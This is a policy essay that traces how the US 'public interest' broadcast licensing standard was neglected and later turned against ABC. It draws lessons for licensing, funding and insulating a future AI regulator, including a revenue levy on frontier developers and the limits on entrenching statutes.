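Congress put radio under public control with the Radio Act of February 1927. The Act created the Federal Radio Commission, which could grant licences of up to three years if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase the Act did not define. Applicants had to give up any claim to own a frequency, and the commission could not censor programmes.

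### How commercial stations won the airwaves

In May 1928 the commission told 164 of the country's 600 or so stations to show that they served the public interest, and more than 60 of them closed. That November it moved most of the remaining stations to new frequencies. It gave the best frequencies, on which a powerful station could reach several states at night, mainly to commercial broadcasters.

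In *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), the historian Robert McChesney describes how the Federal Radio Commission preferred stations with good equipment and programmes for a general audience, and regarded many stations run by unions, churches and colleges as serving narrow causes. It made some of them share a frequency with a commercial station that got the evening hours. The number of non-profit stations fell from more than 200 in 1927 to about 65 in 1934.

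Their supporters tried to reverse this when Congress replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934. Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed cancelling existing licences and reserving a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations. Commercial broadcasters lobbied hard against the plan, and the Senate rejected it by 42 votes to 23. The Communications Act of 1934 required the FCC to study the idea, and the FCC recommended against it.

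The FCC did later reserve channels for educational broadcasters, on FM radio in the 1940s and on television in 1952. Few commercial stations were using those channels yet, so reserving them took little away from anyone. The contrast with AM radio, where seven years of commercial broadcasting had made the same reform politically impossible, supports the case for early action.

### A public bargain or a private one

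The usual view is that broadcasters promised public service in return for free use of a scarce public resource, then gradually broke the promise. But Hazlett thinks established broadcasters wanted the public-interest regime because it protected them from competition. The Illinois ruling would have let a newcomer claim any unused frequency, but the 1927 Act required the commission's permission. Politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium, which the First Amendment would otherwise have prevented.

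Hazlett's best evidence is that Congress could have stopped the interference without choosing the broadcasters, by defining separate frequencies and auctioning them. Hoover said in 1925 that preventing interference and selecting stations were different jobs. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, adds that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law after watching it work for seven years, which suggests that it liked the results.

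Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that lawmakers knew about the property-rights option but dispute the motives attributed to them. Anyone could start a newspaper, but the number of possible radio stations seemed limited, and lawmakers feared that a few owners would control political debate. Hoover had warned Congress in 1924 against letting any one group take over broadcasting. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had no stations to protect, also supported public control. In 1926 it wanted licensing to favour non-profit groups and stations' programme records to be open to the public.

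Both accounts are probably partly right, and Moss and Fein do not rule out self-interest. But the debate over the 1934 Act favours Hazlett's account, since by then Congress could see which stations the system had helped, and it voted down the main proposal to help the others. The accounts also differ on what to expect from enforcement. The weak enforcement that followed was a failure if licensing was a bargain with the public, but it was part of what the incumbents had been promised if the bargain was with them.

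### From the Blue Book to the 1996 Act

In March 1946 the FCC published a report on stations' public-service duties, known as the Blue Book for its cover. It compared what stations had promised in their licence applications with what they broadcast, and found large gaps. The FCC said that when deciding whether to renew a licence, it would consider how much time the station gave to local live programmes, public affairs and unsponsored programmes, and whether it carried too much advertising.

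Broadcasters called this censorship and accused the report's writers of communist sympathies, a damaging charge at the start of the Cold War. Republicans won Congress that November, and the commissioners were reluctant to fight. No station lost its licence under the Blue Book. The best-known test case involved WBAL in Baltimore, which the report had criticised at length. A rival group applied for the station's frequency, but the FCC renewed WBAL's licence in 1951.

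The narrower fairness doctrine of 1949 required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. When a Pennsylvania station refused free reply time to Fred Cook, a journalist whom a preacher had attacked on air, the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), holding that because frequencies were scarce, the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

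The ruling gave the standard its strongest legal support, but the doctrine already had a partisan use. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that Democrats had organised and funded fairness complaints in the 1960s to harass right-wing stations. The FCC rarely went beyond ordering reply time. In 1970 it refused to renew the licence of WXUR in Pennsylvania, the only station to lose a renewal largely on fairness grounds.

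### The viewers who took away a licence

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, supported segregation on air and excluded black speakers, although about 45% of the people in its area were black. In 1955 it interrupted a network programme featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and two black residents of Mississippi asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence.

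The FCC replied that viewers had no right to take part. It heard objections only from parties that a station harmed economically or through signal interference, which in practice meant other broadcasters. It gave WLBT a one-year renewal and told it to improve. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that viewers did have standing and ordered a hearing. At the hearing, the FCC put much of the burden of proof on the viewers, and it then renewed the licence for three years. In 1969 the court, dissatisfied with the FCC's handling of the case, cancelled the renewal itself.

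A non-profit company took over the station in 1971, seven years after the first petition, and ran it until the FCC chose a permanent owner at the end of the decade. Viewers in Jackson never lost the channel, which made it easier for the court to remove the licensee.

The WLBT viewers needed seven years and two court rulings against the FCC to win. Their case encouraged hundreds of petitions against other stations, and many broadcasters negotiated with local groups over hiring and programmes, but hardly any of the petitions succeeded.

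### Deregulation

By the 1970s the FCC had set some numerical targets under the public-interest standard. Its staff could renew a television licence without a vote of the commissioners if, among other things, the station devoted at least 10% of its time to programmes other than entertainment. Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan made chairman in 1981, thought viewers' choices were a better guide to the public interest than such targets. The FCC dropped most of the targets for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984. It also cut the renewal form for most stations to about the size of a postcard. The FCC could do all this without Congress changing the standard, because the targets had never been in the statute.

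The fairness doctrine ended in a similar way. In 1986 a court ruled that Congress had never written it into law, so the FCC was free to abandon it. Congress passed a bill the next year to write the doctrine into law, but Reagan vetoed the bill, and in August 1987 the FCC abolished the doctrine as unconstitutional. Majorities in both chambers had voted to keep it, but they needed two thirds to override the veto because earlier Congresses had left the rule to the FCC.

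Congress made broadcast licences longer and easier to renew. In 1981 it extended the three-year term to five years for television and seven for radio, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed eight years for both. A station that would once have faced eight renewals over 24 years now faces three. ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over its own licences, sets out the 1996 test, under which the FCC "shall grant" renewal if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and shows no pattern of abuse. The Act also stopped the FCC from considering whether another applicant would do better, unless it had already decided to refuse the current licensee.

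### Why the FCC almost never refused

Surveys by broadcasting scholars counted about 140 stations that lost their licences between 1934 and 1978. Thousands of stations came up for renewal every three years for much of that time, so the rate of loss was well below 1%. Most of these stations had lied to the FCC or broken technical or financial rules, and very few lost their licences only for serving the public badly. ABC says the FCC has renewed the licences of all its own stations every time since the first went on air in 1948.

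The vague standard was one cause. A station that broadcast little local news could point to its charity appeals or its weather reports, and the FCC had no agreed way of showing that these weren't enough. Refusing renewal on such a judgment also exposed the FCC to accusations of censorship, which the Act forbade.

The FCC's limited choice of penalties also weakened enforcement. Until 1960 it could not fine broadcasters, so it had few options between issuing a reprimand and taking away a broadcaster's business. A rough example with invented numbers shows why this was a weak deterrent. Suppose a licence is worth $200 million and the FCC takes it from one offender in 1,000. The average offender then risks losing $200,000. If the FCC instead fined half of all offenders $2 million, the average offender would risk $1 million. The fine would be one hundredth the size of the original penalty but would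 deter five times as much, because the FCC would be willing to use it far more often.

The FCC's habit of renewing licences also gained legal protection. The longer it renewed almost every licence, the more reasonable it was for owners to borrow and invest on the assumption that renewals would continue. In 1978 the Supreme Court recognised that a station with a good record had a "legitimate renewal expectancy". By then, a refusal would have upset the plans of lenders and buyers who had relied on decades of approvals.

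Broadcasters also had unusual political reach, because members of Congress wanted to appear on local stations. Some members had a financial interest too, including Lyndon Johnson, whose wife owned a station in Austin. When the FCC did try to remove a large owner, RKO General, for misconduct, Congress let it keep one of its most valuable licences. A 1982 law guaranteed RKO five more years for its New York television station if it moved the station to New Jersey, and it did.

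### The standard revived against ABC

The FCC had stopped enforcing most of the standard, but Congress never repealed it. Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, has used it far more aggressively than his recent predecessors. Hindustan Times' *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* quotes him telling an interviewer that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people", with free airwaves in return for public service, which is almost word for word the bargain account of the 1927 Act.

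Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences after it hosted a 2024 presidential debate. A conservative group complained to the FCC that ABC's Philadelphia station had favoured his opponent. The FCC's enforcement staff dismissed the complaint on 16 January 2025, and six days later, under Carr, the agency reinstated it. In March the FCC began investigating whether diversity programmes at Disney, which owns ABC, amounted to illegal discrimination. That September Carr threatened ABC over remarks by its late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel, about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days.

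On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within a month, although their licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The day before, Trump had demanded Kimmel's dismissal over a joke about the first lady. According to ABC, the FCC had not required an early renewal application in more than fifty years before that week. The law doesn't allow the FCC to grant a renewal until 30 days before a licence expires, so applying early couldn't get the licences renewed any sooner, but it could lead to a hearing on whether the stations should keep them.

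The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) denies any retaliation. It argues that Disney answered the discrimination inquiry inadequately, that a longstanding rule allows early renewal when an investigation needs it, and that the stations can keep broadcasting until the courts finish with the case. The legal basis is respectable, since courts have long held that deliberate discrimination in hiring can count against renewal.

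Carr's own statements make the denial hard to accept. In July ABC and NBC declined to carry a speech by Trump about election security. According to Reason's *Brendan Carr Says ABC's Refusal To Air a Trump Speech Could Affect* (2026), a critical opinion piece, Carr said the decision would be considered in the review of ABC's licences, though the decision had nothing to do with hiring. In 2017, when Trump wanted networks punished for their news coverage, then FCC chairman Ajit Pai replied that the law gave the agency no such power. Trump appointed both chairmen, and the statute did not change in between.

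Mediaite's *'Licenses Are Not Sacred Cows'* reports that conservative groups petitioned the FCC not to renew the licenses of ABC's stations, accusing ABC of political bias among other things. The stations ran commercials with a code that took viewers to the FCC's website, much as Uber had directed its customers to officials in Virginia. The FCC received more than 150,000 short comments, most of which supported renewal.

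On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, stopped the FCC's review of ABC's licences while ABC's lawsuit continues. *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that she also refused to dismiss the suit. According to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*, she found that ABC could probably prove retaliation, and counted at least 11 times Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away the network's licences. She declined to issue the broader ban on threats that ABC wanted. The ruling is preliminary. In TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*, Carr predicts that the FCC will win on appeal and says it is acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts".

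ABC has lost no licence, but the threat seems to have affected its programming somewhat. IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'* (2026) reports that ABC told the court it had changed its political bookings on *The View*, a daytime talk show, and its handling of presidential coverage. It also put a candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television. ABC had a legal interest in stressing these effects, though the changes also did it some harm.

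A penalty that a regulator almost never imposes can still make a company change its behaviour. The FCC could threaten the licences of one company that the president disliked, but it could not credibly threaten to close every station that neglected local news, because there were too many of them and the offence was too ordinary. The targeted company had to take seriously even a small chance of losing its licences, and defending itself was expensive whatever the outcome.

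Histories of the 1927 Act differ on whether Congress intended anything like this. The Act's ban on censorship suggests that it didn't. But in the early 1930s the radio commission took a Los Angeles preacher off the air for attacking public officials and other clergy, and Hazlett argues that politicians had wanted from the start to influence what stations broadcast. On either account, the standard did little to protect viewers in Jackson, and it gave a president with a grievance considerable leverage over broadcasters.

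### Writing licence conditions that last

An AI licence with a "public interest" or "responsible development" condition would risk both neglect and misuse. The regulator might renew the licence automatically for decades, and then a president who disliked a chatbot's answers about him might order an early review. A specific duty is harder to neglect or misuse.

In 1990 Congress told television stations to serve children's educational needs without saying how much programming that required, and some stations claimed *The Jetsons* as educational. In 1996 the FCC set a guideline of three hours a week. Most stations met it, though programme quality varied. In 2007 Univision, a Spanish-language network, agreed to pay $24 million for counting soap operas towards its hours. The FCC had never got a comparable result from the general public-interest standard, and it didn't have to threaten anyone's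 licence to get this one.

An AI law could list duties that an inspector can check, such as keeping logs, testing for named dangers and securing model weights. It could also rule out any condition on a model's political content, and tie each kind of breach to a response the regulator would be willing to use.

| Breach | Response |
|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | Daily fine set as a share of revenue |
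| Missed safety test | Fine, and no release until an outside evaluator has run the test |
| Repeated breaches | Shorter licence, with a monitor at the developer's expense |
| False evidence or defiance of an order | No licence for the developer's next model |
| Continued defiance | Loss of the company's licence |

Only the last of these would threaten a model that hospitals already use, and the WLBT case suggests how to make even that threat credible. Jackson kept its channel because another operator could run it. A statute could let a court appoint an administrator to keep a developer's released models running after the company lost its licence, much as regulators keep a failed bank's accounts open. This would be harder than running a television station because the administrator would need the developer's engineers and computing contracts. But it would give the regulator an alternative to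 switching the models off.

Renewal needs a test that an applicant could fail. The 1996 Act told the FCC to grant renewal unless it found something seriously wrong, so a regulator that didn't look would always renew. An AI law could require developers to prove about every three years, with an independent audit, that they had met each duty. Past renewals should create no right to another one. Before reopening a licence early, the regulator should have to identify the duty it thinks the developer broke and publish its evidence. The FCC would have had trouble meeting that condition over a speech that ABC chose not to broadcast.

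Outsiders should be able to challenge a renewal, because the FCC would never have acted against WLBT on its own. But the petitions against ABC relied on the same standing that the WLBT viewers had won. The two challenges differed mostly in what the standard allowed each group to allege. If challengers can complain only that a developer has broken a listed duty, and can go to court when the regulator refuses to act, they can still expose a lenient regulator without giving a hostile one an excuse to punish a company for its models' output.

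## Funding the regulator and protecting its leadership

Clear duties do little good if the regulator lacks the staff to check that companies meet them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, still has almost all its legal powers but has largely stopped using them. The report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which Congress's auditor, GAO, published on 1 December 2026, found that almost 40% of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirement or voluntary departure. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It used to start between 8 and 56 cases a year, and has started one since adopting its new priorities. Its leaders say they are reducing the burden on business and respecting the limits of the law. They also want to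 cut the workforce by 67%, which would leave about 570 posts.

Budget cuts can do similar damage more slowly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had almost 1,000 staff in 1980 and about 400 in 2007, when companies had to recall millions of Chinese-made toys, many of them for lead paint. Throughout those years, presidents could dismiss its members only for stated causes, but this did not protect its budget.

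Vacant posts can stop an agency from making decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, needs two members to decide a case. It had fewer than two from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 appeals piled up.

An AI regulator would lose staff to the companies it oversees. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the banking agencies pay above that scale, and could do the same for an AI regulator.

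### Who pays and who decides

An agency's independence depends both on who provides its money and on who decides how much it may spend.

| Source | What speaks for it | Whom the agency depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Elected representatives review the spending every year | The committees that write the budget, and anyone who lobbies them |
| Industry fees | The companies that create the work pay for it | The companies, especially if they help to set the terms |
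| Fixed claim on another body's income | The agency needs no yearly vote | Whoever has to request the money, and judges who interpret the formula |
| Multi-year grant | The agency can plan and hire a few years ahead | Whoever holds power when the grant ends |

Congress often combines industry fees with appropriations. Drug companies and nuclear operators pay fees to their regulators, but the regulators can spend only what an appropriations law allows. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can spend its fees without a vote in Congress.

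### The consumer bureau's claim on the Federal Reserve

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from yearly budget fights. The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed must pay it from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that Congress must approve spending. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two, holding that a law satisfies the rule if it names a source of money and a purpose.

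In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by about 46%, from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. It did so in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's parliamentarian had advised that an earlier version, which set the cap at zero, broke the rules for such bills. The Senate's 60-vote threshold therefore protects an agency's funding much less than it protects most statutes.

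In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings with which to fund the bureau. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, stopped asking the Fed for money. According to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory in Rise Economy* (2026), he asked Congress instead, with no assurance that it would agree.

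Three federal judges have rejected the Justice Department's reading, though it has serious defenders. Kaplinsky (2026) argues in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* that it fits the statute's text and the Fed's accounting principles, and that past practice can't override a statutory limit. The first judge to reject it, Amy Berman Jackson, noted in December 2025 that the payments had continued "seamlessly" through the Fed's losses, according to Banking Dive. Ten days later Vought requested $145 million for the first quarter of 2026, Kaplinsky (2026) reports in *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed*. A second judge ruled against the administration in March, and a third in September, in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. The September ruling was the first of the three to also find a constitutional violation, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid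 To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

By late 2026 the administration had suspended the cutoff, so the bureau had money but was doing little with it. Its funding formula could keep outsiders from cutting off its money but had no way to make its own leaders open cases. In September a House committee voted 28 to 21 to put the bureau on annual appropriations, according to National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026). The Democratic House that takes office in January is unlikely to pass such a bill.

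The dispute over staffing is less settled. In February, the government argued that an agency's leaders may decide how many people it needs unless Congress has prescribed staffing levels, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument In National Treasury Employees Union* (2026). The employees' union replied that only Congress can disable an agency it created. Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026) reports that a judge has since approved an agreement that pauses the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director. Filling the vacancy would therefore end this protection for the staff.

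An AI law could avoid several of these problems by defining the funding source in accounting terms, making payment automatic instead of waiting for the agency's head to ask, and prescribing a minimum number of inspectors and inspections. A hostile head could still run the inspections badly. Permanent income would also deprive Congress of an easy way to discipline an agency that makes mistakes or starts to serve the industry.

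### Drug fees and review deadlines

The campaign group ControlAI proposes an AI regulator funded by fees. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls the Food and Drug Administration's fee system a "proven approach to industry partnership". That system has made reviews faster, but the evidence on how it affects safety is mixed.

Drug companies had long complained that the FDA had too few staff to review their applications promptly. Under a 1992 law, they agreed to pay fees, which funded many more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to review most standard applications within 12 months, later cut to ten, and urgent ones within six. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

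The auditors also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% before the fees to 3.5% after. But the deadlines may have done harm that does not show up in this average. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied a later set of drugs and also found more safety problems among those approved close to a deadline. Neither study proves that haste caused the problems, since difficult applications might take longer to decide and so be approved closer to the deadline.

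Faster approval also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. On those figures the fees were well worth having. But the calculation doesn't transfer easily to AI, where the harm from the worst outcome might far exceed any benefit from a faster review.

The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry before Congress votes. If the law lapsed, the agency might have to lay off thousands of people, so it needs an agreement more urgently than the companies do. The terms have sometimes favoured speed over monitoring. Until 2002 the FDA couldn't spend the fees on tracking the safety of drugs after approval. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its ordinary funding above a set level. This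 clause is worth copying because it stops Congress from simply replacing public money with the industry's.

### Nuclear fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to recover all or most of its budget from licensees since 1991. It charges applicants about $300 for each hour of staff time, and each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year. The industry doesn't negotiate review targets with the commission every five years, but companies resent paying by the hour for reviews they consider slow.

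Even with the fees, Congress still decides how much the commission may spend. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the commission's budget, later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened a deep cut unless it changed how it regulated. The cut would have saved taxpayers little, because licensees' fees covered most of the budget, but the threat worked, and the commission soon overhauled its inspections.

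Relying on fees from a few companies also makes a regulator's income vulnerable to closures. U.S. utilities closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022, while many of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs stayed the same. Congress capped the annual fee per reactor in 2018 to keep those costs from falling on the remaining plants. There are even fewer frontier AI developers than U.S. reactors, so one bankruptcy could remove a large part of an AI regulator's income.

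### The end of removal protection

For 91 years American law gave the leaders of regulatory agencies some protection from dismissal by the president. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, because they disagreed about policy. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled for the executor, reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly legislative and judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president. Congress relied on the decision to protect the heads of dozens of agencies.

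The Court began to narrow that exception in 2010. In 2020 it struck down the removal protection of the consumer bureau's director, partly because one person ran the agency. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the causes listed in the law. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to one president.

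Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice, and asked why the Federal Reserve should be the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept Fed governor Lisa Cook in her post. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower point that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the charge against her.

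The president could probably remove the members of an AI commission at will. The Supreme Court counts writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, and a commission that licensed or fined developers would be doing much the same. ControlAI's plan relies on commissioners with staggered terms, divided almost equally between the parties. The FTC had staggered terms and a limit on members from one party, but the president still removed the opposition members.

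Two cases before the federal appeals court in Washington may show how far the exceptions reach. *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November the judges considered whether the credit union regulator resembles the Fed closely enough to have the same protection. The other case concerns the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes and doesn't regulate companies. If its dismissed members win, Congress might be able to protect the leaders of an AI body that only investigated and published findings. Another body, under the president's control, would then have to hold the power to block a model.

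### What an AI commission could still rely on

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued that lawyers assessing whether an agency could resist pressure paid too much attention to limits on firing its leaders. She pointed to other features, such as the agency's funding, its staff's expertise and pay, and its control over its own lawsuits. Her argument matters more now that Congress has lost the power to protect agency leaders from being fired.

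Expertise makes political interference easier to see. If career scientists must publish their assessment of a model before the commission votes, a head who ignores it has to do so in public. Good pay helps keep those scientists. An agency that controls its own lawsuits can go to court without the Justice Department's agreement. This helps when the department is busy or unsympathetic, but does little against a president who can dismiss the agency's leaders for suing.

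Congress can also still set an agency's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority requirements, but warns that both could slow or paralyse an agency. An AI law could reduce that risk by requiring a supermajority only for decisions that weaken oversight. Suppose a five-member commission needed three votes to enforce a rule but four to waive one, even with seats vacant. A president who dismissed two opponents of a waiver would have only three votes until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The president could still stop enforcement by dismissing enough members, so the statute would need to impose duties that apply automatically in that case.

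Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal AI law would be another safeguard, because the president can't dismiss them. The 22 states that sued over the consumer bureau's funding show how useful attorneys general can be.

Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that if Congress wants to take power back from an agency the president now controls, it will probably need enough votes to override a presidential veto. For AI, where Congress has granted little power so far, the decision is a reason to settle the safeguards before creating the agency.

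### A levy on the largest developers

The House draft of June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years. A specialist deciding whether to leave a developer for the center would have had to consider that its funding and much of its work might end.

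A levy of about 0.076% on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI could raise the same $100 million a year. Their latest reported annual run-rates are $81 billion and $50 billion, so Anthropic would pay about $62 million and OpenAI $38 million. Even a regulator with the nuclear commission's budget, a little under $1 billion a year, would cost them less than 0.8% of revenue. A government could keep collecting sums this small after the developers became indispensable.

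The difficulty is keeping the money steady. If the statute fixed the rate, the regulator's income would follow the industry's fortunes.

| Situation | Revenue that pays the levy | Income at a fixed 0.076% | Rate needed to raise $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $131 billion | $100 million | 0.076% |
| Revenue doubles | $262 billion | $200 million | 0.038% |
| Revenue falls by 40% | $79 billion | $60 million | 0.127% |
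| Anthropic withholds payment | $50 billion | $38 million | 0.200% |

A 40% fall would cost the regulator $40 million a year, perhaps just as struggling developers began to economise on safety. It is better for the statute to fix the total, adjust it for inflation and divide it among developers according to their revenue. Such a clause would need to settle five points:

1. **Revenue.** Each developer's share depends on its audited AI revenue for the previous calendar year, before any costs or payments to cloud partners. Profits don't matter, so nobody can repeat the argument over "combined earnings".
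2. **Payment.** The money is due on a fixed date without a request from the agency's head, and the agency can spend it without another vote.
3. **Disputes.** A developer pays the assessed amount first and argues afterwards. If it wins, it gets a refund with interest.
4. **Suspension.** A developer whose model the regulator has suspended still owes the levy on last year's revenue, so the regulator loses no income by acting.
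5. **Shortfalls.** No developer pays more than 0.25% of its revenue, and a reserve covers any gap.

Fixing the total also makes disagreements about accounting less dangerous. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is $40 billion a year, a fifth below its reported run-rate. At a fixed rate of 0.076%, using the lower figure would cost the regulator almost $8 million. With a fixed total, OpenAI's share would fall from $38 million to $33 million and Anthropic would pay the difference. Anthropic would therefore have a good reason to check OpenAI's accounts.

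The cap would bind only if combined revenue fell below $40 billion. To build the reserve, the levy could start at 0.1% and raise $131 million a year, enough to save a full year's budget in a little over three years. If one of the two companies then went bankrupt, the regulator could pay its staff from the reserve while it recalculated the other company's share.

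## Making an oversight law hard to repeal

A levy that needs no yearly vote still rests on a statute, and a later Congress could repeal it. A clause forbidding repeal would almost certainly have no effect in Britain or the United States. A legislature that wants its law to last has to ensure instead that repeal would have unwelcome consequences or attract attention.

### The rule against binding successors

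The rule comes from English law. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". He reasoned that a sovereign Parliament has no superior, and that an earlier Parliament able to bind it would be its superior. A requirement for a special majority does not bind a later Parliament any more than an outright ban does. A 2011 Act let the House of Commons call an early election by a vote of two thirds of its members. In October 2019 the government could not get two thirds, so Parliament passed a short new Act by simple majority and the election was held that December.

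Justice David Souter discussed the American version of the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Congress is bound by a written constitution, so it is not sovereign in Blackstone's sense, but American courts adopted his rule anyway. Ohio's legislature, for example, "permanently established" a county seat in the town of Canfield. A later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown, and the Supreme Court upheld the move in 1879.

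Souter also described an American exception. In 1810 the Court stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal any general law, but held that it could not undo acts already done under that law.

### The case for letting legislatures bind each other

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the rule against entrenchment has no good justification. If a law required outside tests of AI models and let Congress repeal that requirement only by a two-thirds vote, a simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause first and then the tests. They would close this gap by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the clause too. A later majority might instead redefine "model" so that the law covered nothing, but Posner and Vermeule point out that courts already deal with that kind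 of evasion in tax law.

Posner and Vermeule find no constitutional ban on entrenchment. Critics say that an entrenched statute is a disguised constitutional amendment. Posner and Vermeule answer that, unlike an amendment, it could not expand the government's powers or remove a constitutional right. Blackstone held that every legislature has equal authority, and they reply that this would remain true if each Congress could bind the next. They also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which everyone accepts even though they prevent a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing, much as an entrenching clause prevents it from ending a law by voting.

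Posner and Vermeule answer the objection that entrenchment is undemocratic with the example of a park. One legislature bans bicycles and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the concrete paths with gravel. Both make it hard for a later majority to bring cycling back, yet only the first seems to have done something improper. Posner and Vermeule think the two cases are alike, and that entrenchment can be useful. For instance, a government that could bind itself to repay its debts might borrow more cheaply. A reckless majority could abuse the power to entrench, but it could also abuse the powers it already has, such as by giving away the treasury or abolishing the army.

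### The replies, and what a drafter can assume

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that the Constitution's framers adopted the English rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors, citing early comments by James Madison. They also think entrenchment would let a bare majority achieve the effect of a constitutional amendment. One of their examples, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), is a Senate rule against tax increases, which would work exactly like a constitutional ban.

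They would generally accept entrenchment only if a law needed the same supermajority to pass as to repeal. If 51 senators could pass a law that only 67 could repeal, the 51 would be protecting their own preferences. If passing the law also took 67 votes, its supporters would have to win over some opponents, which should make it a better law.

Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, argue against entrenchment by citing the clause that lets each chamber of Congress determine its own rules. They read it as giving every Congress full control over how it passes laws. They also fear that "temporary radical majorities" would use entrenchment to make their policies permanent. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, considers their constitutional argument circular because either the earlier or the later Congress must lose some control,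 and the clause does not say which should prevail.

Doran nevertheless concludes from the same clause that Congress could in practice ignore an old two-thirds requirement and declare the repeal valid, because Congress itself decides whether it has validly passed a bill. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute, and Sterk (2003) argues that this makes their case incoherent.

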